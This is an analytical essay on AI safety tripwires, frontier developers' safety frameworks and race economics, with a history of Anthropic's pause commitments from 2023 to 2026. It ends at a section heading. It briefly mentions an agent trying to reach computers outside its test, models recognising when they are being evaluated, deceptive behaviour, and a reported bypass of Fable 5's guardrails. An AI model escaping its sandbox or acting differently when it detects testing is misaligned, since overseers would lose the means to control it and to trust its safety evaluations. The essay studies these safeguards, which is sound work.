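# Tripwires and Incentives in AI Deployment: Which Safeguards Hold Under Commercial Pressure

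## Tripwires, incentives and commercial pressure

In AI safety, a tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that requires a company to stop, restrict or investigate an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began publishing policies based on such conditions in late 2023. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, list dangerous capabilities that future models might have and the protections a company must have ready before it releases a model with those capabilities. Companies also build tripwires into their daily monitoring, both in the software that checks what models and their users are doing and in the instructions for the staff who receive its alerts.

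A company that obeys a tripwire by holding back a finished model loses revenue while it waits, and may lose customers, investors or its technical lead to a rival that keeps going. Commercial pressure is the expected size of that loss. The same company usually writes the tripwire, runs the test and judges the result, so the people who would have to order a delay are employed by the business that would lose from it.

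### The parts of a tripwire

A workable tripwire has six parts: a signal that people actually measure, a threshold at which the measurement counts, a response, a deadline for that response, the name of the person who must act, and the name of the person who may override. A policy can seem complete without the deadline or either name, so their absence is easy to miss.

Some tripwires are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. Companies usually check these with tests before release. Others are behavioural alerts, which concern what a model or its user is doing and can go off at any time during training, testing or use. The table gives an example of each. The capability threshold comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), except for the two names, which are invented. The behavioural alert is entirely invented. It involves an agent, an AI model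 that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as code and the internet.

| Part | Capability threshold | Behavioural alert |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | How well a model can advise a novice who is trying to make a weapon of mass destruction | Logs of what an agent does during a test |
| Threshold | A substantial chance that the novice succeeds, for instance above 10% | One confirmed attempt to reach a computer outside the test |
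| Response | Release only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice; storage that terrorists are highly unlikely to break into | Halt the run, keep the logs, investigate |
| Deadline | Before release | Within one hour |
| Who must act | The executive in charge of the release | The engineer on call |
| Who may override | The board, in writing | The head of security, in writing |

Commercial pressure affects capability tests and alerts differently. A capability test happens at a known time, close to a launch date that sales staff and investors may already be counting on. An alert can come at any hour, and the engineer who receives it may have had dozens that week, most of them false alarms. The engineer is mainly under pressure not to stop expensive work for nothing.

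### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise attached to a capability threshold. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described it this way: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development if necessary. By September 2024 he could cite three detailed frameworks of this kind, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's included a promise to pause when its protections were not ready.

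Several people and organizations contributed to the idea of if-then commitments. Karnofsky had worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he credited the phrase to another paper. According to a forum essay, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others included "if-then commitments" among its recommendations. The newsletter Transformer named METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government as pioneers alongside Karnofsky. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

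*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposes some criteria for setting thresholds. There should be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. The protections should be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones without an elaborate commitment. The capability should also carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The paper lists six candidates, all of them capability thresholds rather than behavioural alerts: help for novices with chemical or biological weapons, help for state programmes with the same weapons, much cheaper mass persuasion, a large boost to a state's cyber operations, much faster discovery or use of software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research.

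Such capabilities are hard to measure because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon. Companies therefore began with easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and took a poor score as reassurance. Once a model passes these tests, they no longer show whether it has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky suggested preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, the company should assume it had crossed the threshold and act. But limit evals are slow and expensive, and a company would need them just when it had a strong model ready to sell.

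Karnofsky wrote that in the long run, voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination.

### Five ways to fail

Commercial pressure can defeat a tripwire at any of its parts:

- Nobody measures the signal. The company skips a test, cuts it short or runs it on an earlier version of the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities.
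- The company moves the threshold, so that a result which would have triggered the response last year does not trigger it now.
- The alert reaches nobody who must act. Software raises it and an analyst reads it, but there is no escalation, meaning that nobody passes it to a person with both the authority and the duty to respond.
- The company redefines the response. In Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, a model that reached a threshold before its protections were ready would lead the company to put development or release on hold, "or implement additional protocols". The framework also left the choice of protections to case-by-case judgement. A company can keep a promise of that kind without stopping anything.
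- Someone overrides the decision. Karnofsky himself suggested that early commitments might include an escape clause, which would release a company from its promise if a rival outside the system came close to building more capable models. He had a reason for it, since a rule that binds only careful companies can hand the lead to careless ones. The clause also means that the tripwire gives way when a rival draws near, which is when the pressure is greatest.

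A moved threshold is the hardest of these to judge, because a good policy should change. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to an early version of a software product, which a company releases in rough form and keeps improving. On that view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it has left open. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is harsher. It lists thresholds that people would have written in 2020, such as a model showing what looks like deceptive behaviour, and argues that companies should pause because models have since met or nearly met them all. Hindsight weakens this argument, since it makes it easy to choose conditions that models have since met. Timing is a better way to judge a revision. A revision probably reflects learning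 if it is made a year before any model comes near the threshold, but the same revision needs much more explanation if it is made in the week of a launch.

### A delay that pays for everyone except the company

A hypothetical example shows why a sensible company might release a model even when a delay would be better for society. A six-week delay for more testing and repairs would cost the company $600 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. That would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, leaving society $400 million better off after subtracting the company's loss.

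The company's own sum looks different. Suppose that lawsuits, fines and lost customers would make it bear 5% of the harm. Waiting then saves it $50 million and costs it $600 million, so it ships. It would have to bear 60% of the harm before waiting paid. In general, a company that looks only to its own account will wait when

share of harm borne × cut in probability × size of harm > cost of delay.

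People have little control over the size of the harm, but the rest of the formula and who applies it give four ways to intervene.

One option is to make the company bear more of the harm, through liability, fines or insurance premiums. In the example, it would have to bear 60% of $100 billion, or $60 billion, and a company that could not pay that much would not be fully deterred.

Making rivals wait too reduces the cost of delay. Much of the $600 million is business the company would lose to competitors during the six weeks, and if they have to wait as well, most of those customers will still be there at the end. A company bearing 5% of the harm would wait voluntarily only if the cost fell below $50 million.

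More informative tests reduce the risk further, because they catch more of the dangerous models and show engineers what to repair. At a 5% share, the six weeks would have to remove more than 12 percentage points of risk instead of one. That is a lot to expect from testing, though a model that carried that much risk would be frightening to release.

The last of the four levers gives the decision to someone who does not lose the $600 million, such as a regulator or an outside assessor. It is the only one that does not change the company's incentives. However, someone who loses nothing from delay may order too much of it.

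### What happens when rivals do the same sum

The company in the example decides alone and faces a fixed loss if it waits, but a real company's loss depends on what its rivals do, and they face the same decision. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two identical firms over two periods, each with a technology that may be unsafe. A safe technology earns a profit and benefits consumers, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which the firm pays only part of the damage. A firm that releases in the first period learns at once whether its technology is safe, and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run tests, which sometimes catch an unsafe technology and never flag a safe one. If one firm releases in the first period and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market.

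When releasing an untested technology loses money on average, two firms acting together would always wait if tests are perfect. Competing firms compare that expected loss with the gain from getting ahead. Choi and colleagues define this gain as the chance that both technologies turn out safe multiplied by the early firm's extra market share, weighted by how much the second period matters. If the gain is larger than the loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, because two early firms split the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

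Whether firms rush can depend heavily on how much of the market the early firm would keep. In a made-up example, the technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the two firms' systems share all their flaws. A safe release earns 1 in each of two equally weighted periods, and an unsafe one costs the firm 1. Releasing untested then loses 0.10 on average. If the early firm would keep 80% of the market, getting ahead is worth 0.135 and both firms rush. At 70% it is worth 0.09, and what the firms do depends on what each expects of the other. At 60% it is worth 0.045, and both wait. A monopolist would wait in all three cases.

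Firms in the model can also wait too long, judged by their combined profits. When tests are poor and the two technologies are much alike, a firm can learn more from its rival's release than from its own testing. Each firm then holds back so that the other will take the risk, even where they would earn more in total if both went ahead. Choi and colleagues also show that if a catastrophe would be bad enough, and the two periods count equally, society does best when neither firm releases early, so a regulator worried about catastrophe need not mind this kind of delay.

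Better tests do not reliably end the race. Their effect rises and falls over the range studied, and when the early firm's advantage is large enough relative to the risk, both firms release early however good the tests are. The right amount of liability is usually less than the full harm, because a delay also deprives consumers of the product, a loss the $600 million example left out. A single firm's choice matches society's when its liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the consumers' benefit for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, it should pay for half the harm. In the delay example, a consumer loss of $600 million would bring the full cost of waiting to $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion it saves, so society would do better if the company shipped, but a company liable for all of the harm would still wait.

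In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". With more firms in the market, each puts a larger share into speed at the expense of safety. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

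This makes liability less useful as a deterrent, since a firm that stays out of the race is no safer from a disaster that a rival causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss, but it argues that well-designed liability can deter an unsafe release even when extinction is possible, because smaller disasters would come from the same failure and a firm cannot know beforehand which outcome it is risking. That seems right, provided the firm expects to still exist and be able to pay for the smaller disaster.

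The Chicago paper puts more weight on market structure and commitment. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner in every case, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few firms.

A rule that makes rivals wait is of little use unless they can quickly check on one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop developing a technology for good. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, the technology advances only to a limited level. If detection is delayed, each would rather stop second, and with a long enough delay the two can race until disaster. Distrust can also keep them racing, since neither stops if each thinks it likely enough that the other never will. The paper opens with remarks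 from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would join it, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

These models leave out most of what goes on inside a company. They treat each firm as a single decision-maker, so an alert cannot get lost between an analyst and an executive, and nobody can rewrite a threshold the week before a launch. The tests in Choi and colleagues' model never raise false alarms, whereas a real company that has lost $600 million to a false alarm will find the next alarm easier to ignore. Firms in that model can also undo a release, which does not help if the harm has already spread. Choi and colleagues point out that real developers differ in how they approach safety, and that the firms in their model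 cannot choose how much to invest in it. The Chicago model includes that choice but is static, as Fudenberg and Koh note, so its firms do not observe and respond to one another over time.

The race models also leave out ordinary accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should make firms invest more in preventing many types of accident, because that kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. On this account, firms neglect rare catastrophes, and the race models should not be read as predicting carelessness about every risk.

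### Four questions, and the cases nobody sees

Theory can show which way the pressure pushes. Whether a particular tripwire stood up to it is a matter of record, and four questions bring that out in any real case:

- Did the system, or the person using it, meet the condition?
- Did the promised response follow in time?
- What did the response cost the company?
- Could an outsider check?

A safeguard counts as having held only if its condition was met, the company responded in time and at some cost to itself, and outsiders could verify all of this. A threshold that no model has reached is untested, however well drafted. A response that cost the company nothing is weak evidence that the safeguard would withstand commercial pressure, because a company will readily suspend a product that hardly anyone buys. If the only evidence is the company's own announcement, the safeguard may well have held,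 but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Researchers can study only disclosed cases of tripwires working or failing, and these are not a random sample. A company may publish an episode because it reflects well on the company, because a regulator or court demands it, or because someone has already leaked it. If an engineer quietly stops a dangerous run, or a manager ignores an alert without consequences, there is no public record. The missing cases could make tripwires look either better or worse than they are, so researchers cannot calculate a success rate from the known ones.

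Even in the known cases, nobody can observe the launch that would have happened without the tripwire. A company that announces a six-week delay for safety may have needed eight more weeks of engineering anyway. One that released on schedule may have dropped a more reckless plan because of the tripwire. The cost of a delay is also a guess, because it depends on sales that never took place. Internal schedules written before the test results came in would settle some of this, if the company kept them and let someone outside read them.

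## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its protections fell behind. It weakened that promise in February 2026. Although no written promise required it to, Anthropic held back one model later that year, withdrew two others after a government order, and postponed training its next generation of models.

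Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that a company could not lead on safety without building advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. That strategy requires a lot of money and a place near the frontier, so a long delay threatens the position that is supposed to make the company useful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

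### The 2023 pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Amodei has called the first of its kind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections a model at that level would need. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own.

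Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the next level's protections in place fast enough, and to resume only once it had caught up. It also promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, so that it would not cross a level without noticing. A rival's progress would not justify continuing. Anthropic could loosen these limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

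No one outside Anthropic had the authority to order a pause or decide that one was due. The company's staff ran the tests, and its leaders judged the results. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to elect some of its directors.

Later versions had more specific thresholds. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described a 2025 update under which Anthropic would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would respond similarly to a model that could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion at the time.

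Anthropic never announced a pause under this pledge. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections already running, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The pledge may have worked as intended, since the prospect of a pause gives a company good reason to build its protections early. But nobody found out whether Anthropic would stop training a valuable model if its policy required it.

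### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table compares the two promises.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Its training is outrunning the protections that the next safety level requires | It has no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it believes it has a significant lead |
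| What it must do | Stop training more powerful models | Delay development and deployment "as needed" |
| What ends the delay | The protections are ready | The argument is ready, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| How rivals affect the promise | They do not, outside an extreme emergency | Their progress can cancel it |

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the new condition, under which Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The old wording required Anthropic to remain stopped for as long as its protections were missing, but now a rival can end the delay by catching up, even if the danger has not changed. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and outsiders cannot observe that belief.

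Delaying also shrinks the lead that the duty to delay depends on. Suppose that Anthropic is three months ahead and regards anything under two months as insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, its duty to delay lapses after one month, whatever its tests have found. The duty never begins if the race is already close. The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model are identical, so neither has a lead and this clause would not have made either of them wait. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals.

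Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had reasoned this way for years, describing its work in a passage quoted by Lawfare as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. A practical argument against tying a pause to test results is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic told investors in a draft of its stock market prospectus that this ability was a "significant limitation" on judging a model's safety.

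Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives". He blamed them for the race itself, saying they had stalled broad regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This answers part of Anthropic's argument, because a company cannot fairly treat competition as beyond its control if it helped to stall regulation. But even if Tegmark is right about how the race began, a company that stops alone in 2026 still faces rivals that have not stopped.

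Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department around the same time is evidence for both sides. The company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic therefore accepted a large commercial loss over a limit it had set, and a rival took the business. In the following days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, which may have offset some of the loss.

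### Holding back Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's most advanced line of models, and experts thought the first of them could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic at first gave it only to key partners, so that they could secure critical software. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He estimated that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is critical of Anthropic.

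The hold is the best evidence in this history that Anthropic will give up something valuable for safety. It lasted about four months and affected the company's strongest product. It was probably expensive, because Anthropic's customers move quickly to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

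Outsiders knew that the public had no access to Mythos, but not whether the model was ready to sell in February or how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was. The company's later results do not settle the matter either. Quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. A lost lead could explain the drop, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other possible causes, including customers' dislike of some Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip.

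It is also unclear whether any tripwire was involved, since Gold attributes the restriction to the model's abilities and mentions no threshold that compelled it. The restriction does fit the logic of version 3.0, because by Amodei's account Anthropic was several months ahead and used part of that lead to be cautious. Its caution would face a harder test if it had a dangerous model and a rival was level with it.

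Restricting access to a model protects people only if the restriction works. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Within weeks it became unavailable to everyone for about 18 days. The decision to withdraw it began with the US government, although the withdrawal resembled another safety pause.

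On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) described the company as forced to do so.

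The government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. That reply suggests that the company would have kept Fable on sale if the government had not acted. Amazon had mixed interests because it owned shares in Anthropic, supplied its computing power and resold its models.

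The department relaxed the order on 26 June, letting selected US organisations use Mythos, and lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

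The withdrawal was fast, costly and visible to every customer, unlike most safety measures. But it is not evidence that Anthropic keeps promises to pause, because the company was obeying an order. It also did not follow from a published tripwire, since nobody had announced beforehand that a flaw of this kind would lead to an export ban. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that extensive safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

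### The announcement of 30 November 2026

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said its call for a slower pace was largely about models that would soon be able to automate AI research completely, and did not apply to its current ones. That distinction is coherent, but it also allowed Anthropic to keep selling everything it had ready.

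The second part of the essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. This time Amodei announced measures that Anthropic would take by itself:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.
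- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the software that detects people trying to use a model for harm. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model.
- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

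Some coverage treated the first two measures as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a public release, while a CNN report carried by Scripps News distinguished the pause in releases from the delay to pretraining. The distinction matters for judging the cost, because holding back a release loses sales right away, while delaying pretraining loses none until the following year, when the finished model would have gone on sale.

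Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei described the pretraining delay as proactive, and that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. On that account, no tripwire triggered the delay. The pause in releases is closer to a release gate, because Amodei said that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". However, Anthropic set that standard and will decide when the classifiers meet it.

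The extra time is useful for security work. Anthropic is setting up restricted computing clusters that should make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The effect of the staff transfers is harder to judge. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of them, though they probably make up a larger share of those who build models. For comparison, Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing power to safety in a sample week in July, a figure The Indian Express took from the company's blog.

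### Was the delay real, and did it cost anything?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Tech Trenches' main objection to the announcement is that the company's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay.

One of those documents is the S-1 that Anthropic publicly filed on 26 October, the prospectus that a company must register before selling shares in the United States. It is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Tech Trenches reports that the risk factors included a statement that Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

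The filing makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity in late November. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when the headlines appeared. Anthropic first presented it to investors as a risk and later to the public as an example of responsible conduct.

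The prospectus makes the company's general position less clear. As Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but any other slowing of frontier development had to involve the whole industry. Yet the same document apparently disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. Perhaps the company regarded that delay as ordinary security work until Amodei made it part of a larger argument.

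Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, and had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research also continued. Amodei called the delays "costly" because, Mathur reports, six weeks is substantial when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It had also committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, which it must pay for whether or not it is training a new model. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic could afford a six-week delay, and any loss will show up in 2027.

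Critics have also pointed to the timing. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, though it admits that this proves nothing about intent. The timing is weak evidence because Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that a warning on almost any date would fall near one or the other. Between the two essays, it launched Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released the new Fable and Mythos, and went public. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within eleven days of at least one of those events.

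### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They ended the day up 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Too much else was happening to conclude from this that investors reward caution.

MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at that day's close. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported the date more than a week earlier. The shares had already gained roughly 11% on the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) connected both gains with the index. MarketBeat also listed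 an analyst's higher revenue estimate as good news that day and the training delay as bad news. If the prospectus had disclosed the delay in October, careful investors had known about it for weeks.

The index change may not explain the whole rise either. Traders who knew the date could have bought earlier. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined a different index in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 offer price and recovered within two weeks of listing.

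At most, the price shows that investors did not see the delay as a disaster. They had been more worried in September, when AI shares fell sharply after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Investors may worry much more about a slowdown that applies to the whole industry than about six weeks at one company. If they did reward Anthropic on 30 November, the delay is weaker evidence that its safeguards can withstand commercial pressure, because there was little pressure that day.

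### The 14-day wait

The wait before using a new model in research is a tripwire in the strict sense. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The wait gives people a chance to find a model's faults before it can pass them on to the next one.

Anthropic exempts research on alignment (making models behave as intended), security and other safety work. The company decides which projects count as exempt work and which as capabilities research, and many could count as either. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which projects qualify, but does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. The complaint is fair, and Anthropic could easily address it, because a computing cluster can log every job that runs on it.

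A fourteen-day wait probably does Anthropic little harm. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. That loss could grow. METR, which had evaluators inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, a wait could slow the work on which the company believes its future depends.

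Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the new Fable 48 days apart. If a law counted both as significant advances, the second would have arrived before researchers were allowed to use the first. Such a rule would change how a company develops models, whereas Anthropic could accommodate its own 14-day wait with some rescheduling.

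### The race to the top

Amodei calls his case for acting first the race to the top. A company at the frontier shows that a responsible practice is possible, then uses "market-like forces" to spread it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

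There is some evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks like Anthropic's, although Anthropic was not alone in promoting the idea. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay calling for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but according to Tech Trenches it contained no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. Companies seem more willing to copy a document or an access arrangement than a costly delay.

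In a post on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can set an example at the frontier only by racing to stay there, which pushes its rivals to move faster. If the practices it spreads are still far from adequate, the world gets a faster race and only modest safeguards. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. He also suspects some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

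The objection about speed is hard to dismiss. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, and that some argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If recruits can carry good practice to other companies, losing respected researchers should weaken that influence. But the second-place alternative has drawbacks too, because a company that falls behind may attract fewer candidates, and rivals would have less reason to care why those candidates chose it.

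In the race models, a company's promise to slow down can influence its rivals if they believe it and can quickly check it. The delay of November 2026 meets neither condition well, because Anthropic can end it at will and competitors cannot see the training schedule. The 2023 pledge was somewhat more credible, since breaking it would have meant contradicting a published rule.

### A dropped promise and several real pauses

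Anthropic's known self-imposed delays, from the first Claude in 2022 to the pretraining delay of 2026, were discretionary. Its written promise to pause never visibly stopped anything. At Anthropic so far, the culture and judgement of the company's leaders may have counted for more than its policies.

Discretion lets leaders respond to a danger that nobody thought to write down. But outsiders hear only of the pauses a company decides to take, and the company breaks no promise by choosing not to pause. With a written trigger, employees, journalists and regulators can at least ask whether a model has met the condition, and a company that doesn't pause once the condition is met has broken its word.

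A pause also depends on who controls the company. Mowshowitz explains that the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to end a pause. This protects Anthropic from commercial pressure from shareholders, but not from the founders' own wish to stay ahead. It also means outsiders cannot force a pause that the founders do not want.

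In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the public should not rely solely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He proposed that the government or licensed outside organisations should test frontier models, and that regulators should be able to block both training and release when the risks are unacceptable. Johnson reported that Amodei considered two ways to slow AI development, and preferred holding back new models until matching safeguards exist over limiting the computing power available for AI research. Holding back models in this way resembles the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and weakened in 2026, except that the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals and someone else would judge whether the safeguards were ready.

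Anthropic's lobbying had been more cautious. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Amodei's later proposal is considerably stronger, but he attached no bill and named no sponsor in Congress.

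## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

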